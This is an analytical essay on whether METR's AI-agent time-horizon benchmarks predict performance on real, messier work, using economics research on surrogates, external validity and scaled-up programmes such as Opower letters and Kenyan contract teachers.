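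To convert an agent's test pass rate into the rate at which colleagues accept its work, someone has to grade the same work both ways. If 49% of the work passes the tests, and colleagues accept 60% of what passes and 5% of what fails, they accept about 32% overall. Someone has to newly measure the 60% and 5% at the company.

Using other AI models as judges doesn't avoid this, because several judges may agree by making the same mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that the judges' verdicts alone generally don't determine the true rate unless their errors are independent. Researchers can still calculate bounds on the true rate if they first use outside evidence to check how often the judges are right.

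### Why a trend needs a second assumption

The calculations so far concern a single model. Forecasting how future models will perform also requires assuming that the relation between benchmark performance and performance on real work will stay the same.

Suppose two future models both score 80% on the benchmark described above. One succeeds on 90% of clean tasks but still 40% of messy ones, perhaps because its developer trained it mostly on tidy problems. The other succeeds on 85% of clean tasks and 60% of messy ones. With the company's original mix of 30% clean and 70% messy work, the first would succeed on 55% of tasks and the second on 67.5%. The two models look equal in a trend of overall benchmark scores, so forecasters would be better off with separate trends for clean and messy tasks.

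If success falls equally steeply with task length in both settings, a constant horizon ratio means that every model's log-odds of success are a fixed number of logits lower on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length. A ratio of 32 is five doublings, or 3 logits at a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling. An agent that succeeds half the time on benchmark tasks of a given length would then succeed about 5% of the time on real work of that length. Rate transfer requires this gap to stay at 3 logits for every later model.

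Measurements of models so far cannot show whether the penalty will stay the same for later ones. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, compares the general problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the rule that emeralds are green and the rule that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, the rise in METR's original horizons is consistent with agents getting better at long tasks in general, or only at long tasks that a program can score. Researchers need evidence from other kinds of work to tell which is true.

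Reynolds also warns that an argument built on two sound studies can still be unsound. One study might show that benchmark horizons will keep doubling, and another that today's agents are nearly as good on a company's own work as on the benchmark. Neither study covers future agents on the company's work, so a forecaster who combines them adds an untested assumption. In a similar case that Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or made-up answers) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

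The relation may also change because people act on it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe what could happen once a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug companies rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and levels in the population change. Researchers can still use the original result, reweighted to the new levels, if a given cholesterol level carries the same risk as before for people on the same treatment. Similarly, a benchmark may still predict ability on other work after AI developers train hard for it, as long as a given score goes with the same ability as before. The forecast fails if developers find ways to raise the score that improve performance on other work less than earlier gains did.

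### Predicting an outcome that nobody can measure yet

The closest formal match to this forecasting problem comes from economics, where researchers often want to know the effect of a policy on an outcome that takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use smaller school classes as an example. A city that has just cut its class sizes can compare pupils' maths and reading scores now, but will have to wait years to see how many graduate. The researchers turn to a second set of data, on pupils whose scores and graduation they can see but whose class sizes they can't. From these pupils they work out how to predict graduation from test scores:

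surrogate index = E(Y | S, X), estimated in the second set of data

Y is the long-term outcome (here, graduation), S is the short-term measures (the *surrogates*), and X is the characteristics the policy can't have affected, such as family background. The index, E, is the average of Y among people with the same S and X. The policy's effect on this index is the estimate of its effect on graduation. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra maths point predicts a graduation rate half a percentage point higher, and each extra reading point predicts a rate one percentage point higher, the estimated effect is an increase of 4 percentage points.

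For AI, the policy is switching from an older model to a newer one. The surrogates are benchmark results, and the long-term outcome is success on open-ended projects. The method needs three assumptions:

| Assumption | Smaller classes | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Pupils in small and large classes are alike, apart from differences the researchers adjust for | The models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions |
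| Surrogacy | For pupils with the same scores and background, class size makes no further difference to predicted graduation | Models with the same benchmark results do equally well on open-ended projects, however developers trained them |
| Comparability | Pupils with the same scores and background graduate at the same rate in both sets of data | Benchmark results predict project success as well for new models as for old ones, and in the same way |

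Benchmark designers can meet the first assumption by giving every model the same tasks. The surrogacy assumption is harder to meet. Athey and colleagues describe a firm that has learned from running informative advertisements that clicks often lead to purchases. If the firm then runs a clickbait advertisement, it gets many clicks and overestimates its sales. Adding a second surrogate, the time people spend on the website, would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave. For the same reason, a forecaster should trust a combination of varied benchmarks more than a time horizon alone.

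A bad surrogate can even move in the opposite direction from the outcome it stands in for. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change to a product increases short-term use but makes people less likely to stay.

Comparability also requires the short-term results in the new data to lie within the range of the old data, which is especially a problem for AI forecasts. A model with a record time horizon falls outside that range, so nobody has seen how projects turn out with such a model. The forecaster has to extend the index beyond anything observed, where the method gives no guarantee.

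When Athey and colleagues tested the method, they had data within the right range. They used a job-training experiment that ran in four parts of California, set aside the long-term results for Riverside, and predicted them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their predictions came close to the effects over nine years. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predicted effects on a company's revenue over 18 months with effects estimated from the actual revenue. After the first month, the two estimates were no longer distinguishable.

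In both cases the researchers could check the method because the long-term outcome had already happened. Without data on that outcome, the core conditions behind the three assumptions together have no testable consequences. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term outcomes in several studies. AI researchers could do something similar by recording, for each generation of models, which benchmark results predicted the outcomes of real projects. This would take years, and models might change faster than the library could grow.

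According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), people in industry sometimes use a simpler version, which they call an "autosurrogate". They take the short-run effect on a measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure. A forecaster who divides METR's horizon by a fixed ratio is doing much the same. This method is easy to calculate and explain, but it has no second surrogate to catch cases where, as with clickbait, the measure improves but the outcome of interest doesn't.

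### The extrapolator's circle

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel described a more basic difficulty, which he called the *extrapolator's circle*. To justify applying a result to a new setting, researchers have to know that the two settings are alike in the ways that matter. But if they know the new setting well enough to be sure of this, they may already know the answer there and not need the original result.

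A company that wants to use METR's results could run into the same problem. To check whether agents succeed on 70% of its own clean tasks and 40% of its messy ones, it could give them a sample of each and grade the work. But it would then have its own success rates and could ignore the benchmark.

Steel replied that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the source, then check the target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. The best step to check is often a late one that every effect has to pass through, because important earlier differences would show up there.

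In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Scientists compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice were extremely good at making it harmless in the second phase, but rats and humans weren't. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. The scientists concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole process in people.

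An AI agent's steps on a long project might be understanding the request, planning, doing the work, noticing mistakes and deciding when to stop. Benchmarks and offices probably differ most in how clear the request is and how easily the agent can spot its own mistakes. A company could test both on a few dozen short jobs without waiting for a year-long project to finish. If agents caught far fewer of their own mistakes without ready-made tests, the company would have good reason to expect a shorter time horizon on its own work than on benchmarks, but it wouldn't know how much shorter.

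Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that Steel's method is better at explaining effects that have already appeared than at predicting new ones. In the aflatoxin case, scientists already had data on people who had been exposed and had developed cancer. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to hand out free mosquito nets in a place that has never had them. The nets will prevent malaria only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing statistics can't show how people will use nets they don't have yet.

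AI forecasts fall between these two cases. Nobody can observe a future model at work, but companies can observe current ones and learn which steps go wrong and whether this changes from one model to the next. That is much better evidence than the malaria planners have, though it won't reveal a problem that appears only on projects longer than current agents can attempt.

Khosrowi also pointed out that reweighting corrects only for differences in how common a feature is, while the same feature can have different effects in different places. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school system but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. Similarly, a gap in an agent's instructions may do little harm if the agent can ask a colleague, but ruin the work if it can't. In that case, knowing how often instructions have gaps would not be enough to predict success.

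He suggested adding qualitative evidence, such as asking villagers what they would do with a free net. People can misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to mislead an interviewer, and their answers won't give the size of an effect. But those answers can show that two places differ in an important way. The people who check agents' work every day could give a company the same kind of evidence.

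### Support factors

The philosopher Julian Reiss thinks that framing the problem as one of external validity encourages poor reasoning, and he wants researchers to concentrate on the target setting. Nancy Cartwright's work on development projects shows what this can reveal. Her *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) distinguishes the claim that a policy "works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us.

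A project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, taught mothers about nutrition and gave their children extra food. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to the project and other nutrition programmes. A project in Bangladesh copied the Tamil Nadu one, but after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in those without it, even though carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

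According to the accounts Cartwright cites, families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else. The project had taught mothers, but they often didn't decide what the children ate, because men did the shopping in rural areas and the mother-in-law ran the women's domain in many households. The project's failure shows how a trial can leave out the conditions its success depended on, though one case can't show how often successful programmes fail when others copy them.

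Cartwright calls these conditions *support factors*. She writes the effect of a programme on each person u as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u) × X(u) + W(u)

Y is the outcome, X is the programme, a is the person's starting point and W covers other causes. b is the programme's effect on that person, which varies with the support factors present. A trial measures the average of b. That average will be the same elsewhere only if each combination of support factors is as common there as in the trial, or by coincidence. The support factors also belong in z, so Cartwright's approach gives researchers a way to choose what to reweight by.

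Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) turned this into a practical guide in *Does this policy work here?*. They advise policymakers to write down every step between a policy and its goal, what each step needs, and what could stop or weaken it. For example, a tax on sugary drinks can reduce sales by making the drinks more expensive, but only if shoppers notice the higher price and care about it more than they want the drink. In one case, the tax raised prices less than planned because manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks.

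For an AI agent on one of METR's original tasks, the support factors include complete instructions, a fixed goal and files that nobody else is editing. Many offices lack some of these, but an office may also have support factors that the benchmark lacks, such as a colleague who can answer questions. So not every change from the benchmark to real work has to lower an agent's success rate.

Cartwright also thought policymakers should look for the conditions in which a policy does the most good, rather than follow the usual advice to look for a setting similar to the original trial. Companies can do this with agents by choosing which work to hand over, writing fuller instructions and building tests before the agent starts. An agent might then do better than a reweighted benchmark score predicts, because the company has changed the work to suit the agent. But it is much harder to adapt work such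 as choosing a research direction.

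## What happened when successful experiments were scaled up

The nutrition project in Bangladesh was one case, but economists have also compared early trials with wider use across groups of programmes. They usually found smaller effects in wider use, with losses ranging from about a quarter of the effect to all of it. Their explanations help show which differences between a benchmark and real work are likely to matter, though some of these explanations apply only to programmes that people run.

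### The same contract under two employers

In 2009 Kenya's government announced money for schools to hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, at lower pay than civil servants. Earlier trials in western Kenya and in India had found that pupils learned more with such teachers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether pupils would still learn more if the government ran the programme. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. The charity World Vision managed a contract teacher at each school in one group, the Ministry of Education did so in another, and the remaining schools got no contract teacher. World Vision and the ministry used identical contracts.

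After 17 months, pupils in World Vision's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and maths than pupils in schools without a contract teacher. The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures adjust for each school's test scores before the programme began. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, which nearly eliminates the gap between World Vision and the ministry. The ministry's schools started with somewhat better scores, so final scores alone overstate how effective its teachers were. The researchers checked the random draw and the tests, found no serious faults, and attributed the imbalance to chance. Adjusting for it is reasonable, but without the adjustment there is little evidence that the ministry did worse.

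Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The ministry paid salaries later than World Vision, made fewer monitoring visits, and kept the posts filled for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with World Vision's 13. It also hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country four months into the trial, and the national teachers' union responded by demanding permanent jobs for them. Fixed-term contracts are supposed to motivate teachers because they have to do well to be renewed, but teachers who expected the union to win had less reason to worry about that. Bold and colleagues call this explanation tentative, but a small trial run by a charity could not have revealed the problem.

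### A letter that saved less in later places

Opower, an American energy company, ran a programme that stayed almost the same everywhere, unlike the Kenyan programme, which changed when the ministry took it over. Opower posted households a two-page letter that compared their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies.

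Few programmes are ever tested in as many as ten trials. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households in Opower's first ten trials to predict the average energy saving in the next 101. Using two standard methods, he predicted savings of 1.67% and 1.92%. The true average was 1.26%, so the forecasts were too high by about a third and about a half.

Both methods adjusted for differences between households, much as the transport formula adjusts for age, and one of the adjustments made the forecast worse. In the first ten trials, homes with electric heating had saved more than others. Later areas had more of these homes, which raised the prediction by about 0.24 percentage points, yet households there saved less. Across individual areas, predicted savings did not correlate with actual savings.

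Allcott traced much of the problem to which places had joined first. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and people there also responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned electricity companies mostly waited for results from elsewhere, and their customers responded less. Within a company's territory, managers often started with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Economists call this *site selection bias*, which means that the places that test a programme differ from the places that might use it later in ways that change its effect. This can happen even when nobody rigs the results. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 companies and worked with the first ten that agreed.

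Areas that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less on average. The features of the electricity companies that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of this decline, so a forecaster who used them to correct for site selection bias would still have been too optimistic. Judging by how much savings varied between areas, the average of ten randomly chosen areas would typically have missed the overall average by about 0.14 percentage points, a third of the smaller error above.

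### How much results vary from one study to the next

All 111 Opower trials at least found a saving. Other programmes are less consistent. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used a collection of 635 evaluations covering 20 kinds of development programme, such as microfinance, school meals and bed nets. She modelled each result as a sum of three parts:

result = average effect + this study's own difference + sampling error

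In slides for the same project, Vivalt (2019) attributed only 9% of the variation to sampling error, which larger trials could reduce. The rest came from real differences between studies, such as where the programme ran and who ran it.

She then asked how well the result of one study predicts the result of a similar one. *Generalisability*, Collins's chapter in an online guide to trial design, reports the published figures. The prediction has the right sign 61% of the time and typically misses the size by about 249%. A forecast that a programme will raise school enrolment by 4 percentage points would therefore typically be off by about 10 points. Knowing more about each study usually helped only a little. For cash payments that require children to attend school, accounting for the most informative study characteristic reduced the variation in enrolment effects by about a fifth.

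Vivalt also found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size, so the Kenyan result fits a wider pattern.

An AI forecaster who has measured the horizon ratio at one company is in a similar position to a government with one evaluation. The ratio could be quite different at the next company, and the forecaster would not find this out by testing more tasks at the first.

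### Nudges in journals and in government

Some effects shrink at scale because the original studies overestimated them. Nudges are small changes in how people receive a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for government agencies. The journal trials covered about half a million people, and the nudge units' trials covered 23 million. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

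The nudge units had given DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial, including the failures. Journals contain only the trials that researchers chose to write up and editors chose to print. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no statistically significant result had only a 10% chance of getting through both steps.

This selection distorts results most when trials are small. The typical journal trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could detect an effect 80% of the time only if it was 6.3 points or more. That threshold is about 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error was about 2.25 points. A measured effect has to reach 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, to count as significant. A nudge that really raised take-up by 1.4 points could reach significance only if chance made it look at least three times as effective as it was. The nudge units typically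 had about 10,000 people in each group, so a measured effect of 0.6 points was enough to be significant.

After correcting for selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos put the average effect in the journals at 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. In their 2020 paper, they concluded that publication bias, made worse by small samples, could explain the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, they attributed about 70% of the gap to publication bias and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics had used more face-to-face contact, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The two groups had not tested the same nudges, so neither figure measures how much less effective any particular nudge became when it was scaled up.

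The researchers also asked people to guess the nudge units' average effect before seeing it. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. Among people who worked on nudges for a living, the median was 1.95 points. This is some reason to ask people who use AI agents every day how far the agents fall short of their benchmark scores, and to give their answers more weight than those of people who know the agents mainly from published results.

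### Five causes, and what they correspond to in AI

*The Science of Using Science* (Suskind, Al-Ubaydli and List, 2020) presents an economic model of scaling that covers when evidence is strong enough to act on, which people a programme reaches, and the situation in which it runs. In *The Voltage Effect*, List names five causes of shrinking effects: false positives, unrepresentative people, unrepresentative situations, spillovers and rising costs. He told UChicago News that scaling is "a weakest link problem", since one of the five can be enough to make a programme fail.

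In *John List's The Voltage Effect*, Collins thought that all five causes made sense but complained that List, who is known for testing claims with experiments, based his claims about scaling on his own experience. The five causes are still a useful checklist for AI benchmarks, though they don't show how large each problem is.

False positives can inflate METR's trend line, which runs through the models that were the best available when they came out. A model is more likely to look like the best if chance has made its measured horizon too long, so the horizons on the line will tend to be overestimates. The error could also grow over time and make the trend look steeper than it is, because measurements have become noisier as fewer tasks remained hard for the models. The effect is probably small, since METR has measured few models and most of the record-setting ones beat the previous best by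 a wide margin. Selection could inflate scores more when developers run many benchmarks and announce only their best results.

List's remedy, which Collins quotes in *Scaling*, is to replicate ideas that show early promise. Replication is good at exposing lucky results, but Opower's first ten trials produced similar results and the forecast based on them was still wrong. Similarly, rerunning an agent on the benchmark will not show whether the benchmark resembles real work.

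**Unrepresentative people.** This problem has the closest match in AI, with benchmark tasks in place of people. METR chose tasks that a program could score, and developers can train models most easily on the same kind of task. Checkable tasks are therefore more likely to enter the benchmark, and agents are probably better at them. Similarly, environmentalism made an area more likely to adopt Opower's letters and made its residents respond more. Companies that adopt agents early may also be unrepresentative if they tend to have well-tested code and enthusiastic staff.

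**Unrepresentative situations.** Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did relatively well and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have been better off with drugs. Similarly, an AI agent has support factors in a benchmark that it may lack in an office, such as complete instructions, though a company can improve its instructions much faster than a hospital can train surgeons.

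**Spillovers.** The Kenyan union might never have reacted to 64 teachers as it did to 18,000. Similarly, a company that runs a thousand agents could have problems that one agent never causes, such as conflicting changes to the same program. A time horizon can't include such effects, because each agent in the benchmark works alone on its own copy of a task.

A school system that needs thousands of teachers may have to pay more or accept worse ones. In Kenya, offering a higher salary increased the share of months in which a school had a teacher by about 12 percentage points. AI models don't have this problem, because every copy of a model is equally capable. But hard-to-verify work also needs skilled people to check it, and they are scarce, like good teachers.

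### Programmes that kept their effect

*From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes years of failures and fixes in scaling up a teaching method from the Indian education charity Pratham. The method taught children according to what they could already do, whatever their age. When government schools adopted it, teachers could choose whether to group children by achievement, which was the central part of the method. Pratham then removed that choice, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How to scale up a pilot program*. In 2012–13 the researchers tested the new version in 400 schools, half of which received the programme, and this time the results were positive.

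In areas with a very weak teaching culture, even this was difficult, so Pratham got permission from the authorities to run "learning camps" with volunteers inside schools. Pratham needed five randomised trials to reach a version that could work on a large scale. It succeeded by finding the step that went wrong and redesigning it, which is close to what Steel and Cartwright recommend.

Bold and colleagues also found that some designs in the Kenyan trial did much better than the average. Pupils gained about 0.4 standard deviations where teachers earned the higher salary and the school's management committee was trained to oversee them, but this figure is uncertain because only 16 schools had both. The best way to hire also seemed to depend on who was in charge. The ministry did best when officials hired the teachers centrally, while World Vision did best when schools hired their own. The national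 programme didn't use the designs that had worked under the ministry.

Other programmes needed fewer fixes. Bold and colleagues mention mass deworming as a success that governments have delivered on a large scale. Handing out pills is much easier for a bureaucracy than managing teachers. In Vivalt's slides, one study could be used to predict the sign of the next study's effect at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets against malaria and text-message reminders for attendance. These programmes have few steps between the treatment and the result, so less can go wrong in a new setting. But delivery is only part of the problem. Vivalt's data on deworming also show large real differences between studies in how much weight children gained.

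This suggests that AI agents' benchmark results will carry over best to work in which few steps depend on the office, such as writing a function to a complete specification. A company could also copy Pratham by requiring every agent to run a fixed set of checks instead of leaving the checks to each user.

### How far the analogy goes

If the developer supplies the same version, a deployed AI model has exactly the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as the model that took the test. Much of what went wrong in Kenya therefore can't happen to it, because scaling up doesn't involve replacing it with a less motivated version. In this respect AI agents are more like Opower's letters than Kenya's teachers. But the letters are also the best evidence that exact copies don't guarantee the same results. They were almost identical everywhere, yet the saving ranged from 0.5% in one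 area to 2.6% in another because the households were different.

Social programmes may also be more fragile than AI agents. A letter can save electricity only if people change their habits, and even then it saves less than 2%, so small changes in how people react can remove much of the effect. An agent completes a programming task by itself, so a difference in setting would have to be fairly serious to make it fail.

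The table shows roughly what such losses would mean for a forecast. It starts with tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time and reduces that success rate in the same proportion as each effect shrank. It then converts the drop into a horizon ratio, using the earlier example's slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, and into a delay, at 3.6 months per doubling. These are illustrations, not estimates, because success rates may not shrink as the effects of letters and nudges did.

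| Loss of effect | Success falls from 50% to | Horizon ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opower: 1.67% predicted, 1.26% found | 38% | 1.8 | 3 months |
| Nudges, corrected for publication bias: 3.2 points to 1.4 | 22% | 4.4 | 8 months |
| Nudges, uncorrected: 8.7 points to 1.4 | 8% | 17 | 15 months |

If rate transfer holds, even a sixfold loss would delay open-ended work by little more than a year. With a complete loss, as in the ministry's schools, the agent would never succeed.

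The economic studies can't show whether rate transfer holds, because they compare a programme at roughly one stage of development in different settings. To test rate transfer, economists would have to take a series of improved versions, test each one both in a small pilot and at scale, and check whether results improved equally fast in both. None of these studies did that. Pratham's five trials come closest, since the programme's results at scale improved from one version to the next, but there was no matching series of small pilots for comparison.

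Opower's savings fell with each year's new areas because it was moving into places where people responded less, not because its letters were getting worse. The decline therefore isn't evidence of a widening gap. AI agents' results could decline for a similar reason if companies start by giving them the work that suits them best. This is another reason to track each kind of work separately from one model to the next.

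Allcott's results also suggest how to measure the ratio. A few dozen tasks drawn at random from a company's work and graded by people could be a better guide to that company than hundreds of tasks chosen because a program can score them. But he warns against giving up controlled experiments to get closer to the setting of interest. When he estimated savings without a control group, by comparing electricity use before and after the letters began, his estimates were so far off that randomised trials from other areas predicted the savings better. A company that compares its output before and after adopting agents could make the same mistake, because many other things may also have changed.

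## Messier tasks and other domains within the benchmarks

Testing agents on a random sample of a company's work takes a lot of labor because people have to grade the results. METR tried easier checks when it published its original trend in 2025. Kwa and colleagues sorted their own tasks by messiness, repeated the analysis on a benchmark METR had not written, and gave agents a few real tasks from METR's own work. METR later applied the method to fields such as mathematics and driving.

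The 2025 checks covered models up to OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of under two hours. By late 2026 the best horizon had doubled more than four times, so the checks show how well the trend carried over among models much weaker than the best ones at that point.

### Messy and clean tasks

METR's messiness score counts how many of 16 features a task has. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Some features concern the setting, such as whether an early mistake could do permanent damage. Others concern feedback, such as whether the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer, or has to work out what would make the result useful because the instructions don't specify it.

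The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest tasks in the suite were less messy than a lot of open-ended work.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what a task's length alone would predict. If that linear trend extended to writing a research paper, the success rate would be 47 to 96 points below the rate on an average task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing the average task would then almost never write a good paper. But nobody has tested the trend above a messiness score of 8, and it must soon flatten because success rates can't fall below zero.

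The penalty may also be exaggerated. The researchers chose features that they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warned that the scores might predict less well for much later models. In one experiment, they took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

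Agents also struggled when they got no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved working out a hidden mathematical function when each test of it was costly. On one task of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt, but its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time, according to METR's March 2026 modelling note.

The most important comparison for forecasting is between the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks that take under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau or a much slower trend in the messier half.

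### Two readings of the same result

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the online publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin pointed out that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argued that this should have been the headline result, because METR had described messiness as a way of capturing how its tasks differ from hard real-world ones. METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its paper had already reported that performance on the messier half was improving at a similar rate to performance on the less messy half.

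Both sides can cite the same results because Witkin is discussing the level of performance and METR the rate of improvement. The level matters more to an employer deciding whether to use an agent today, while the rate matters more to a forecaster, as a calculation by Kwa and colleagues shows. If the horizon starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. If the true starting horizon were half as long, that would add 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, that would add 4.8 years.

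Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains the low success rate in the messier half. On the shorter messy tasks, success rose by 40 percentage points, so the best model must have succeeded at least 40% of the time.

The equal rise in success rates doesn't show that the horizons grew equally fast. Suppose success went from 40% to 80% on clean tasks and from 5% to 45% on messy ones. At the earlier example's slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, the clean horizon would have doubled about three times and the messy horizon about four and a half times, so the gap would be closing. If success instead went from 55% to 95% on clean tasks and from 30% to 70% on messy ones, the gap would be widening. METR's result rules out an obvious stall on moderately messy tasks, but the ratio between the two horizons could have changed in either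 direction.

### Work from outside the suite

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects whose solutions a program can check. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

METR suspected that the human times were inaccurate. The benchmark's annotators had only estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code a little. When METR's contractors tried four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The analysis had counted each as a 3.9-minute task. Weak models mostly solve easy tasks, so these low estimates made their horizons much too short and the later rise look too steep.

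This also distorted the horizon ratio. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. The ratio seems to have fallen from about 8 to below 1 in less than a year, but much of that fall may reflect how people estimated the times. To tell whether the gap between a benchmark and real work is stable, researchers have to time people the same way in both.

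The third check used six jobs from METR's own code that nobody had filtered for automatic scoring. The project's maintainers graded each *pull request*, or proposed change to the code, as they would a colleague's. A change they could merge as it stood got full marks, and one that needed a fundamental rethink got none. The model o1 averaged at least 0.85 on each of two jobs and zero on each of the other four.

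Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the three models never managed it in about 30 attempts. o1's repeated failures look surprising by the maintainer's time, which is far below the model's 39-minute horizon, but less so by the contractor's time, which is more than twice that horizon. The contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools. The models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider project.

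Hand grading was also more consistent when the graders knew the project. Maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors, who took more than twice as long to grade each attempt. Six jobs and three models are too few to show whether agents were improving at this kind of work as fast as on the benchmark.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons on scientific questions, maths contests and competitive programming were similar to those on METR's software tasks. In visual computer use, where an agent operates programs and websites from what it sees on the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

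| Field (July 2025) | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, scientific questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable with the others | 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Over 50% success on videos of about an hour | The measure may not apply |

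If horizons double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap puts computer use only 21 to 27 months behind, as long as it keeps improving at the same rate. But driving improved much more slowly. A field that doubles every four months gains about 2.4 doublings a year on driving, so the ratio between their horizons would grow about fivefold every year. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but a field whose horizon doubles slowly can still fall far behind.

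AI can also lag far behind on simple physical tasks. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

More recent figures from other benchmarks mostly come from fields close to METR's own. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026 on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, although a language model had estimated the human times. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. It used two different curves, which gave roughly the same model rankings and horizon lengths. But according to the paper, a horizon summarises one benchmark and depends on the people and tasks chosen, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

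Some readers answered Witkin by pointing to METR's cross-domain study. In a reply at Transformer, he said that the benchmarks share too many faults to confirm one another. He said many rely on annotators' guesses about how long tasks take people, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. His argument weakens the case for a general doubling time of a few months, because shared errors could produce similar trends. Shared errors explain the differences between domains less well, since the same method found much slower progress in driving and much shorter horizons in computer use.

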